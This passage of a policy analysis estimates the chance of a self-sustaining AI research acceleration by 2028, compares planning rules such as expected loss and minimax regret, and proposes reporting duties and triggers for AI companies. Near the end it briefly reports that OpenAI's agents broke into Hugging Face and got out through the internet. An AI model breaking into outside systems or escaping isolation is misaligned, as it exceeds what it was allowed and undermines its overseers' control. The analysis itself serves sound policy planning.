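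If each doubling of the pace needs twice as much progress as the last, the pace doubles only once a year. If each needs three times as much, the doublings take 12 months, then 18, then 27, so the acceleration weakens. Anthropic's pace has doubled once, which is too little evidence to tell which of these is right. Cotra's extrapolation is therefore a good reason to take 2027 seriously, but it isn't a reliable way to predict a date.

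### Building an estimate from parts

It helps to define the event before estimating its probability. Here, the event is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress by the end of 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows that progress. This assumption is especially important for a government. If its forecast already counted on its own intervention, it might see a low probability and conclude that it didn't need to intervene.

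Three things have to happen. AI has to be doing nearly all AI research by then, the returns to research effort have to be high enough for acceleration, and no other limit, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, can get in the way. The probability is:

P(automation) × P(high enough returns, given automation) × P(no other limit, given both)

A planner in the summer of 2026 might have used 0.6 for automation, following Clark. For returns, 0.7 would have been reasonable, since most historical estimates of *r* were above 1 but had wide ranges. The evidence on chips was about evenly split, which suggests 0.5 for the absence of other limits. Multiplying the three gives 21%.

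| Part | Central value | Plausible range | Product if only this part changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-full automation by the end of 2028 | 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 11% to 28% |
| High enough returns | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 15% to 27% |
| No other limit | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 8% to 34% |

Raising any of the three numbers by a tenth of its value raises their product by a tenth, so the most important number is the one that could be furthest wrong, which is the chance that no other limit gets in the way. The two estimates of how easily researchers can substitute for chips support opposite conclusions, even though they use the same company data. The product is 3% if all three numbers are at the bottom of their ranges and 58% if all are at the top.

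For a later date, a planner mostly has to change the probability of automation. For example, raising it to 0.8 for 2030 gives a product of 28%. The product leaves out some routes to acceleration, such as one in which people still do part of the research, so it is probably a little low.

AI systems could make estimates like this much cheaper. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But the numbers for returns and other limits are conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one thing is if another happens, and Alexander lists these among the tasks on which nobody yet knows how well AI does.

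### When the parts depend on each other

The easiest mistake is to estimate each part separately and multiply. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, AI research is fairly easy for AI, and the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. In the other it is hard, and they are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The averages are still 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5. But the chance of a self-sustaining acceleration is 65% in the easy world and 3% in the hard one, which averages to 34%, rather than the 21% you get by multiplying the averages.

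Learning that AI had automated the research would make it more likely that we were in the easy world, so the other two probabilities should rise. The chance of high enough returns is 0.8 given automation, and the chance of no other limit is about 0.71 given both automation and high enough returns. Multiplying these by the 0.6 chance of automation gives the correct figure of 34%.

Some links pull the other way. Davidson points out that the less someone believes AI caused the recent speed-up, the more they should raise their estimate of the returns to research, because ordinary effort must then have produced more progress than expected. (This doesn't follow if the company also hired or added experimental compute much faster than before.)

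Planners can also count the scarcity of chips twice, by using Eth and Davidson's final estimate of *r* for the returns and then lowering the third number because chips are scarce. Eth and Davidson had already lowered their estimate for that reason.

### Short trends, shared sources and wrong models

Forecasts of METR's time horizon depend heavily on which period's trend the forecaster extrapolates. METR originally found that the time horizon doubled every seven months. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time at about three and a half months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and the trend since 2023 is a doubling about every 131 days. Over two years, the time horizon would grow about 11-fold at the first rate, 116-fold at the second and 48-fold at the third.

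*METR Time Horizons* includes a guess that the fastest rate would end in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer scale up reinforcement learning so quickly. That would be a reason to expect a slowdown even if every data point so far fit the trend exactly. The record of acceleration at Anthropic is even shorter, at about a year.

Forecasts based on short trends also move a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the group's dates got only slightly earlier in August. By November the dates had moved sharply again. Revising a forecast when new data arrives is good practice, but a date that moved by more than a year in one quarter could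 easily do so again, in either direction.

After METR's report, several well-known forecasters moved in the same direction within about two weeks. Their forecasts are not fully independent evidence, because Lifland and colleagues name the report as the biggest single influence on their new forecast, and Cotra and Davidson both start from it too. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended a different trend, based on Anthropic's record of how much research Claude does. That trend reached near-full automation by the end of 2027, which Todd described as consistent with other methods, but the data also came from inside Anthropic.

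Suppose the report justifies doubling the odds of a self-sustaining acceleration (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). That would raise the probability from 21% to 35%. A planner who heard about the same report from five forecasters and doubled the odds each time would reach 89%.

Another mistake is to adopt a model's output as the overall probability without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. If METR is right, that is about what happened. The model may still have been built carefully, but the 4% assumed that it was sound. Someone who saw a one in five chance that the model was badly wrong, and a 30% chance of the speedup if it was, should have said about 9% overall (0.8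 × 4% + 0.2 × 30%).

Lifland and colleagues then kept the model but looked only at the simulated futures that matched METR's finding. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, and it got later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May. Filtering makes the model fit the latest evidence, but whatever made it wrong in August may still be there. The group says it couldn't reach strong conclusions about the cause. Its simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and its final forecast of "likely" in 2027 fits that range better than the February date.

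### Updating on a report that progress has doubled

Bayes' rule gives the size of a reasonable update. Let *H* be a self-sustaining acceleration by the end of 2028, and let *E* be a credible report that a leading company's progress has doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Then:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not H) × P(not H)]

A planner might start with a 21% probability that the acceleration is coming. If it is, a report like this by late 2026 is fairly likely, say 60%. If it isn't, the probability of such a report is lower, perhaps 30%, because AI might have caused a growth spurt or METR might have given AI credit for something else. Tadepalli, for instance, now thinks experimental compute is a likely driver of Anthropic's acceleration. Given such a report, the probability that the acceleration is coming rises to (0.21 × 0.6) / (0.21 × 0.6 + 0.79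 × 0.3), or about 35%.

The size of the update depends only on the ratio between the 60% and the 30%. A report that had a 4% chance of appearing if a self-sustaining acceleration were coming and a 2% chance if it weren't would justify the same update. A surprising report therefore isn't automatically strong evidence of such an acceleration. Many people found METR's result astonishing. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

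People can reasonably disagree about the ratio. METR's estimate falls to 1.1 times under some methods, and most of its best evidence is secret. A sceptic who thought the report was 50% likely if the acceleration was coming and 35% likely if it wasn't would move from 21% to only 28%. Someone who thought the report had a 10% chance of appearing without the acceleration coming would move to 61%.

Updating the three parts one at a time is a useful check on the answer. Davidson makes a strong update towards early automation, a smaller one towards higher returns, and hardly any on whether chips will be a bottleneck. Davidson gives no numbers, but raising 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.8, 0.75 and 0.55 fits that description and gives a product of 33%. The parts also give a probability for each of the other outcomes.

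| Outcome at the end of 2028 | Before METR's report | After it |
|---|---|---|
| People still do a substantial part of AI research | 40% | 20% |
| AI does nearly all of it, but returns are too low and the speed-up fades | 18% | 20% |
| Returns are high enough, but another limit prevents a self-sustaining acceleration | 21% | 27% |
| The acceleration sustains itself | 21% | 33% |

The two middle rows add up to 47% after the report, more than the chance of a self-sustaining acceleration. Davidson expects automation to make progress much faster in these outcomes too, even if progress doesn't keep accelerating.

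Anyone who chose 0.6 for automation after reading METR's report has already used the evidence and shouldn't update on it again.

### A range a planner can defend

A planner can defend a probability anywhere from about 15% to 50% for a self-sustaining acceleration by the end of 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Someone who started at 10% and shares the sceptic's view of METR's report would end up at about 15%. Someone who started at 34%, because the parts are linked, and thinks the report was twice as likely if the acceleration is coming as if it isn't, would end up at about 50%. An intelligence explosion is less likely, because the acceleration could be mild. A probability below 5% or above 80% would need an argument that one of the three parts is almost settled, and nobody has published a convincing one.

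Forecasters' track records don't show which end of the range to prefer. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. This favours the upper half of the range. But when Epoch AI examined a survey of predictions for 2025, it found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had done no better than people who expected it later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to about 75%, and by November they judged that the speed-up from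 AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

Neither superforecasters nor experts consistently expect slower progress. In the pilot, the superforecasters gave the tripling less than half the probability that the experts did. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030.

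People near the top of the range tend to trust METR's judgement about the evidence it couldn't publish, and expect AI to get better at choosing experiments before chips run short. People near the bottom suspect that growing computing power contributed more to progress than METR thinks, and that the last tasks to automate will be the hardest. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. Much of the disagreement is about speed and extent, since a sceptic can accept that AI is taking over more of its own development and still expect that to take a decade.

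Experts and superforecasters in METR's pilot disagreed most about consequences. The experts' median probabilities for extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or world energy use doubling or halving in a year, were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume a threefold acceleration, but the gap remained. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AI had reached human level across the board, while the superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes.

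## How should a planner choose when the probabilities are disputed?

Planners can't count on forecasters to agree. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, describes a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts debated the risks of AI for months without converging. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that nobody should be sure when AI will transform the world, and that planning can start without that certainty. Choosing a plan can be easier than agreeing on a forecast, because the same plan may be best over a wide range of probabilities.

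### Three plans and two futures

Suppose a government can choose among three plans. Under *full commitment*, it immediately adopts every measure it would want in the fast scenario. Under *waiting*, it does nothing until that scenario is obvious. Under *staged preparation*, it starts now on the work that takes longest, watches for warnings, and adopts the expensive measures only if a warning comes.

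The losses in this table are invented and in arbitrary units. They include the cost of the measures and any harm the measures fail to prevent.

| Plan | Loss in the fast scenario | Loss in the slow scenario | Expected loss if the fast scenario has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment now | 10 | 6 | 6.8 |
| Waiting | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Staged preparation | 18 | 2 | 5.2 |

If *p* is the probability of the fast scenario, then:

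expected loss = p × (loss in the fast scenario) + (1 − p) × (loss in the slow scenario)

For staged preparation at 20%, this is 0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 2 = 5.2, the lowest of the three. Staged preparation remains the best plan as long as the probability of the fast scenario is between about 6% and 33%. Waiting is best below that range, and full commitment is best above it. So an official who puts the probability at 10% and a colleague who puts it at 30% can both support staged preparation.

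Even people whose estimates fall just outside the range lose little by accepting staged preparation. Someone who puts the probability at 5% would prefer to wait, but expects staged preparation to cost only 0.3 more than waiting. Someone who puts it at 35% would prefer full commitment, which they expect to cost 0.2 less than staged preparation.

The 15% to 50% range defended in the previous section is for a self-sustaining acceleration by the end of 2028, which could be milder than the fast scenario. If the same range applied to the fast scenario, waiting would never be the best plan, and the remaining disagreement would be about how much to do now. Even at 15%, waiting has an expected loss of 7.5, compared with 6.6 for full commitment and 4.4 for staged preparation.

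### What different rules assume

Minimising expected loss requires at least a rough probability. It also treats a loss of 50 as five times as bad as a loss of 10. A planner might reasonably disagree, because societies recover less easily from very large losses. If a loss twice as large counts as four times as bad, full commitment becomes the best plan at any probability above 12.5%, including 20%.

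A planner who doesn't trust any of the probabilities can use *minimax regret* instead. The regret of a plan in a given future is its loss minus the loss of the best plan for that future. Full commitment has a regret of 0 in the fast scenario and 6 in the slow one. Staged preparation has regrets of 8 and 2, and waiting has 40 and 0. The planner chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which here is full commitment.

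Because minimax regret ignores probabilities, it would still lead a planner to commit fully if the fast scenario had a one in a thousand chance, even though the expected loss would be about 6 for full commitment and 0.05 for waiting.

Adding an option that the planner would reject can also change the choice. Suppose the government could repeal its existing AI rules, gaining 3 in the slow scenario but losing 60 in the fast one. The government wouldn't choose repeal, because it would have by far the largest regret. But repeal would be the best plan for the slow scenario, so including it adds 3 to every other plan's regret there. The largest regret of full commitment rises to 9 while that of staged preparation stays at 8, so the rule now leads to staged preparation.

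The mistakes listed in Rob Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) include minimising regret instead of maximising impact, and treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. Minimax regret is still a useful check on how badly a plan could turn out, but a planner with even a rough idea of the probabilities shouldn't ignore them.

### What would better information be worth?

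If the government knew in advance which scenario was coming, it would choose full commitment in the fast scenario and waiting in the slow one. With a 20% chance of the fast scenario, its expected loss would be 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2. Without that knowledge, its lowest possible expected loss is 5.2, so perfect information is worth 3.2. This value peaks at 4 when the fast scenario has a 33% chance, where staged preparation and full commitment have equal expected losses.

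Real evidence is worth much less than perfect information. A study might give the right answer 80% of the time, whichever scenario is coming. If it points to the fast scenario, the probability of that scenario rises from 20% to 50%, and the government should choose full commitment. If it points to the slow one, the probability of the fast scenario falls to about 6%, where waiting and staged preparation are equally good. The study lowers the expected loss from 5.20 to 4.56, so it is worth 0.64, a fifth of the value of perfect information.

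Evidence has no value for this decision if the planner can stick to the same plan whatever it shows. The previous section treated METR's report on Anthropic as having a 60% chance of appearing if the acceleration was coming and a 30% chance if it wasn't. For a planner who starts at 20%, such a report raises the probability of acceleration to 33%, where full commitment and staged preparation are equally good. If no such report appears, the probability falls to 12.5%, and staged preparation is still best. The planner can choose staged preparation either way, so the report has no value for their decision. It would be valuable to someone who started at 25%, because it would move them to 40% and change their choice.

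### Why waiting can lose the option to act

Being able to decide later, with better information, has its own value, which economists call *option value*. In the slow scenario, the government pays 2 for staged preparation and never uses most of it, but it has bought the ability to bring in stronger measures quickly.

Waiting can close off options even though it commits the government to nothing, because the government can no longer act once too little time is left. If a warning came early enough to bring in every measure from scratch, the loss from waiting would be 10 in the fast scenario and zero in the slow one, the same as with perfect information. The loss of 50 comes from assuming that preparation takes longer than the warning allows.

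The Netherlands faces this problem because a flood barrier can take decades to plan and build. Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, describe the approach of the Delta Programme, which protects the country against floods and water shortages. To find the latest date on which they can decide, planners estimate when the existing defences will stop being good enough, then subtract the *lead time*, the time needed to study, prepare and build the next measure.

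A legislature that needs two years to pass a law must start six months before AI research is fully automated if the law is to be in force by the tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues calculate. If officials also need three months to confirm a warning and agree on what it means, the warning has to appear nine months before full automation.

Some indicators give much earlier warning than others. The Delta Programme used simulated weather to see how soon it could detect climate change if the world were heading for 4°C of warming by 2100. In half the simulations, a growing shortage of rainfall became statistically clear between about 2025 and 2035. A change in average summer river flow took about ten years longer to show up.

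Haasnoot and colleagues note that indicators close to the cause of a change usually give the earliest signals, while indicators of its effects are more convincing to the people who have to act. Measurements inside AI companies should therefore give an earlier but less convincing warning than employment figures.

Shortening the lead time helps as much as an earlier warning. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends improving decision-makers' understanding now, so that they need less time to catch up at the crucial moment. Haasnoot and colleagues accept that waiting for any signal may be too risky when a measure takes very long to implement and being late would be disastrous.

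### Testing a plan until it breaks

The example so far has treated the losses as known, but real planners dispute them as well as the probabilities. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019) use the term *deep uncertainty* for cases where experts don't know, or the parties can't agree, how a system works, how likely the outcomes are or how much each outcome matters. They warn against the usual method of making a forecast and then choosing the best plan for it. For example, most forecasts of traffic through the Channel Tunnel left out budget airlines and how ferry companies would change their prices in response to the tunnel. Twenty years after it opened, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than predicted.

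Researchers at RAND developed an alternative called *robust decision making*. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes ask which actions today would serve our long-term interests, instead of what the future will bring. Lempert (2019) explains in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that the method uses computers to improve decisions rather than predictions. Analysts test a plan against a very large number of possible futures and look for what the bad results have in common. Then they change the plan to deal with that weakness and test it again. Lempert demonstrates the method on a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies for cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

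A very small version can be done by hand. Staged preparation loses 18 in the fast scenario, but that could be an average of two quite different results. Suppose it loses 12 if the warning comes in time, which has an 80% chance, and 42 if the warning comes late. The average is still 18. The last row of the next table is a revised plan, in which the government brings the slowest measures forward instead of waiting for a warning. The fast scenario again has a 20% chance.

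| Plan | Fast scenario, warning in time | Fast scenario, late warning | Slow scenario | Expected loss if 80% of warnings are in time | Expected loss if 50% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment now | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Waiting | 50 | 50 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Staged preparation | 12 | 42 | 2 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Staged preparation, slowest measures first | 12 | 22 | 3 | 5.2 | 5.8 |

Staged preparation does badly only when progress is fast and the warning is late. If only half of warnings arrive in time, it becomes slightly worse than full commitment. The revised plan loses slightly more in the slow scenario, and its expected loss under the original assumptions is exactly the same. But it nearly halves the worst loss, and it remains the best plan when warnings are less reliable than expected.

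A real analysis would vary many more things, such as the cost of the measures, how well they work and whether companies obey them. It would take far more effort than a table, but AI meets the three conditions under which Marchau and colleagues think the effort is likely to be worthwhile: uncertainty is deep, the system is complex and the planner has many policies to choose from.

### Building in points for revision

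Even a well-tested plan will need changing. Marchau and colleagues describe a method called *dynamic adaptive planning*, in which planners decide at the start how they will change the plan. They set out what the plan has to achieve and what has to be true for it to work. They then list the ways it could fail and deal immediately with the most likely ones. For the rest, they choose things to monitor, called *signposts*, set the level of each that will trigger a response, and prepare the responses in advance. If an event undermines the assumptions behind the whole plan, they rethink it.

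One example is loosely based on Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The airport uses its existing runways more efficiently and draws up plans for a new runway, but builds it only if demand reaches a set level. Drawing up the plans early costs little and lets the airport respond years sooner. KLM, which operates over half of the airport's scheduled flights, might move many of them to Paris. The airport can *hedge* against this by preparing to convert its terminal for passengers who aren't changing planes. It can also try to *shape* events by building a closer relationship with KLM, so that the airline is less likely to leave.

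The loss table leaves out shaping because it treats the probability of the fast scenario as fixed. Suppose a government could reduce that probability from 20% to 15%, for example by persuading companies to automate more slowly. The expected loss from staged preparation would fall from 5.2 to 4.4, so the reduction would be worthwhile if achieving it caused less than 0.8 in other losses. The forecasts in the previous section assumed no deliberate slowdown, so a planner can't use them to estimate how large a reduction is achievable.

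Planners can also write the conditions for revising a policy into the policy itself. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes a climate policy that ensures emissions fall but has a safety valve to stop the reductions from becoming too expensive. An AI rule could similarly expire or weaken if it cost much more than expected.

### Objections to acting early

Once the possible losses include human extinction, expected value can seem to justify anything. If every loss in the fast scenario were 1,000 times as large, full commitment would be the best plan whenever the chance of that scenario exceeded about 1 in 2,000, and hardly any evidence could then change the government's mind.

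The case for staged preparation doesn't depend on such numbers. If the fast scenario has a 20% chance, staged preparation beats waiting as long as waiting would lose more than 26 in that scenario, about half the figure in the table. Multiplying all the losses by 1,000 also assumes that full commitment would still prevent four-fifths of the harm, and few people could say which laws would reduce the risk of extinction that much. A planner should count only the difference a plan would make. Strong action also carries a tiny chance of disaster, since emergency powers over AI could help a government entrench itself permanently. A planner can reasonably refuse to act on chances that no evidence supports, but that doesn't justify ignoring a 15% chance.

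False alarms are a more practical worry. If a warning system goes off in 80% of fast scenarios and 10% of slow ones, and the fast scenario has a 20% chance, a third of the alarms will be false because slow scenarios are four times as likely. Officials who have already acted on one false alarm may hesitate at the next. If that hesitation reduced the chance of responding in time from 80% to 50%, the expected loss from the original staged plan would rise from 5.2 to 7.0.

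Planners can match the response to the strength of the signal. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest that a weak signal can be enough to start research or preparation, while a large investment normally needs a stronger one. A false alarm then wastes a few months of officials' time instead of shutting down an industry. Announcing in advance how many false alarms to expect would also help. Neither measure will fully protect a government's credibility, which is another argument for the revised plan that depends less on warnings.

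Precaution can also protect the companies that are already ahead. Complying with a rule might cost $50 million a year, which is 0.1% of OpenAI's annualised revenue but half the revenue of a startup that earns $100 million. Delay also harms people, such as patients who would have lived if a medicine had arrived sooner. A planner who has left these harms out of the table should raise the losses in the slow scenario. If those losses double for both full commitment and staged preparation, staged preparation is best at probabilities from about 11% to 50%. The correction weakens the case for full commitment much more than the case for staged preparation, because full commitment imposes the most on everybody before anyone knows whether the measures are needed.

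The hardest objection to answer is that the real future may not be among those the planner considered. The loss table covers only two futures and leaves out others, such as a growth spurt. Marchau and colleagues warn that scenarios tend to stay close to business as usual, and that assuming the wrong range of futures can have severe consequences.

Adding more scenarios helps only up to a point. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues that used 14 features of how AI might develop, such as how fast it advances and who leads, whose possible values combine into more than 15 million scenarios. They used expert forecasts of each feature to reduce these to four, but that brings back the disputed forecasts that scenarios were meant to avoid. Robust decision making can handle far more scenarios, but a computer can't test a plan against something its model leaves out.

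The best protection is probably to keep some capacity that isn't tied to any scenario. Officials who understand the technology, a legal right to get information from companies, and unallocated money would all be useful in a future nobody had listed. A government also needs to be willing to abandon its plan, though that is harder to secure in advance.

### Agreements that depend on not knowing

Flexibility is usually worth a sacrifice, but some agreements are possible only while the parties don't know who will end up better off. For example, two homeowners can agree to insure each other against fire only before either house burns down. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this idea to an intelligence explosion.

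Its main example is a deal between the United States and China. Suppose that one of them will gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let it take nearly all future resources, and that each has a 50% chance. The winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. Both governments value each tenfold increase equally, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

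On that scale, the gamble is only as good as a guaranteed 100 units, which is halfway between 1 and 10,000 when counting in factors of ten. Sharing equally would give each side 5,000. Together, the two sides need only 200 units to be as well off as if they had gambled, so the other 9,800 are the gain from making the deal. The gain shrinks as the outcome becomes clearer.

| Chance that the leading side wins | Gain from a deal, as a share of all resources |
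|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 37% |
| 99% | 9% |

Learning the truth was worth 3.2 to the single government choosing a plan earlier, but it destroys the bargain between two governments that want to insure each other, because the side that knows it will win has little reason to share. Forethought shows that, under its assumptions, the expected gain can only stay the same or shrink while the governments wait.

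The two governments could agree to an equal split even if they disputed the odds, because each would accept unless it thought its own chance of winning was above about 92%. Both could sign while believing they were 80% likely to win, though they couldn't both be right. But the example depends heavily on how much they dislike risk. A government that cared only about the expected number of units would see no gain from the deal, even if it put its chance of winning at 50%.

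Enforcement is a bigger problem, because whichever side pulled ahead would be tempted to break the agreement and no higher authority could stop it. Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow in step and watch each other closely, so that neither could get far enough ahead to gain from cheating. They might also build AI systems that enforced the terms against their own makers. Forethought is unsure whether this would work, though more hopeful than not. Monitoring would be especially difficult in a software-only acceleration.

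People may also sign away things they don't yet understand. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests safeguards that could help, such as limiting how much anyone can commit, perhaps to 10% of their future resources, and letting an impartial body cancel deals that were clearly unwise when people made them.

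An agreement can also include a scheduled review. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for one after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. With AI, though, a fixed end date could encourage both sides to race for a stronger position before the next negotiation, and the new terms would favour the winner.

Committing to an agreement early therefore makes most sense when the parties would refuse the same terms once they knew who was ahead, when each can check that the other is complying, and when a mistake wouldn't be permanent. An agreement between rival governments to let inspectors measure each other's AI progress comes much closer to meeting these conditions than a permanent division of the world's future resources. The governments would give up little in the slow scenario, and the inspectors would make any larger agreement easier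 to enforce.

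## Which policies should be adopted now, and which should wait for a trigger?

A government that has chosen staged preparation still has to decide which measures belong in which stage. An agreement that let rival governments inspect each other's AI companies would do little harm if progress stayed slow, but a legal limit on how fast companies may improve their models could do a great deal.

### Adopt, prepare or hold back

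A measure is worth adopting now if its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks even in the slow scenario. Otherwise, the decision depends on how long the measure takes to introduce. Nobody can develop a reliable way to verify a treaty in the months between a warning and a crisis, so that work has to start early, even though governments may never need it. A measure should wait for evidence of acceleration if officials could impose it within weeks and it does damage for as long as it is in force.

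Chan and colleagues group their proposals by purpose: seeing what companies are doing, constraining it, and adapting to the results. The table instead groups the main proposals by when to adopt them.

| Measure | Timing | Main cost | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reports on automated research | Adopt now | Staff time, and the risk of leaking methods | Officials could pass one company's secrets to another |
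| Independent audits and evaluators inside companies | Adopt now | Evaluators' pay, and more people with access to secrets | A company could pick friendly evaluators |
| Emergency plans and war games | Adopt now | Officials' time | Emergency powers could outlast the emergency |
| Tools for verifying agreements | Prepare now | Years of research | Inspectors could spy |
| The ability to pause research in data centres | Prepare now | Engineering now, idle chips if used | A government could switch off a company it dislikes |
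| Limits on scaling up automated research | Hold back, but write the law now | Later products and cures, and ground lost to rivals | A government could slow every company except a favourite |

Reports and audits are cheap. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Repeating it every quarter at five companies would take about a dozen people, or roughly $6 million a year if each person costs $500,000. The companies' own staff would also have to spend time on it, but the total cost would still be tiny compared with the companies' revenues.

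The information would also be useful if progress stayed slow. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, which would help show whether a shortage of chips is holding automated research back. They also want companies to report incidents involving internal AI systems. These reports would be useful even without an intelligence explosion, since OpenAI's agents have already broken into Hugging Face. The strictest requirements would apply only to companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or exceed a set threshold, so most start-ups would be exempt from them.

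The ability to pause research costs much less to build than to use. OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on computing power this year. If half of that goes to research, a one-week pause would idle almost $500 million worth of computing power, unless the company could use it to serve customers. Building the ability mostly means ensuring that data-centre operators can tell research jobs from other work, and deciding who may order a pause. But it would be dangerous if a hacker or anyone else who might misuse it gained control. A law could require a judge to approve any pause within a few days and the government to disclose each one publicly.

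Some measures should be adopted partly now and partly after a trigger. Chan and colleagues suggest running certain tests and uses of automated researchers on isolated networks. It makes sense to isolate tests of hacking ability now, since the agents in the Hugging Face incident got out through the internet. Isolating all automated research would slow everyday work so much that only evidence of acceleration could justify it.

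Work on defences that take years to build should also start now. Better medical countermeasures would help against natural outbreaks as well as AI-designed viruses. Chan and colleagues also want limits on governments' own use of AI. Officials are unlikely to accept such limits once they hold a large advantage.

### What the law asks about AI inside companies

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (2025) also requires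 large developers to publish safety plans, and gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how to do this. Companies that sign it agree to assess risks such as loss of control throughout a model's life, and to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model when they put it on the market. The Act's duties mostly depend on a model reaching the market, so it is unclear how far they apply to an unreleased model that a company uses for its own research.

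All of these rules address danger rather than the speed of research. California counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A company whose research had become ten times as fast could leave that out of its summary to California if it judged such an incident unlikely.

Chan and colleagues conclude that existing mandatory frameworks either don't adequately cover internal AI research or don't specify which indicators companies must report. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but each chooses which ones to publish, so outsiders can't compare them.

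A legislature could close much of the gap with a fixed list of indicators, a monthly schedule and a duty that begins when a company first uses a model internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes a similar duty in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants the law to require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally.

### How to design a trigger

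Monthly reports would be an improvement on California's three-month schedule because the amount of progress that a delay hides grows with the pace:

hidden progress = reporting lag × pace

If AI is advancing twice as fast as before, a three-month-old report misses what would have been six months of progress at the old pace. At ten times the old pace, it misses thirty months' worth. Even monthly reports would then leave a government ten months behind by that measure, so it would need evaluators inside the company who could raise an alarm within days.

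A trigger needs an indicator, someone to measure it, a threshold, a response and a way to reverse the response. The obvious indicator is how fast a company's best internal models are improving. Publicly sold models are a poor substitute because they can be months behind. The rate of improvement has to be reported alongside the growth in the company's chips and staff, because a company that doubled its pace by buying chips needs a different response from one that doubled it by using AI to do research. Tracking the share of research that AI does would also help, because that share should rise before the pace does.

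Companies have the data, but they have a reason to stay below any threshold that would cost them money. They can also miss problems in good faith. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic went eleven months without noticing a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

Outside evaluators are a better choice, provided that the company doesn't control what they publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of another part of the company's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any passage, but it did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR had better terms for its November assessment of the pace of research, and published a table of the important evidence it could and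 couldn't discuss.

A law could go further by giving evaluators a right to the data and the government a right to the full report. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites the precedent of banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. American nuclear plants have resident inspectors too. A levy on all the leading AI companies could pay for the evaluators without letting any company choose its own.

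A low threshold gives more time but also more false alarms. The table assumes that 80% of measurements fall within a factor of 1.5 of the true pace, which is close to the range METR allowed around its estimate for Anthropic. The months in the table come from the accelerating case of Chan and colleagues, in which progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

| Threshold, compared with the old pace | Chance that one measurement reaches it when the true pace is only 1.25 | Months from threshold to tenfold pace | Months left after a three-month lag |
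|---|---|---|---|
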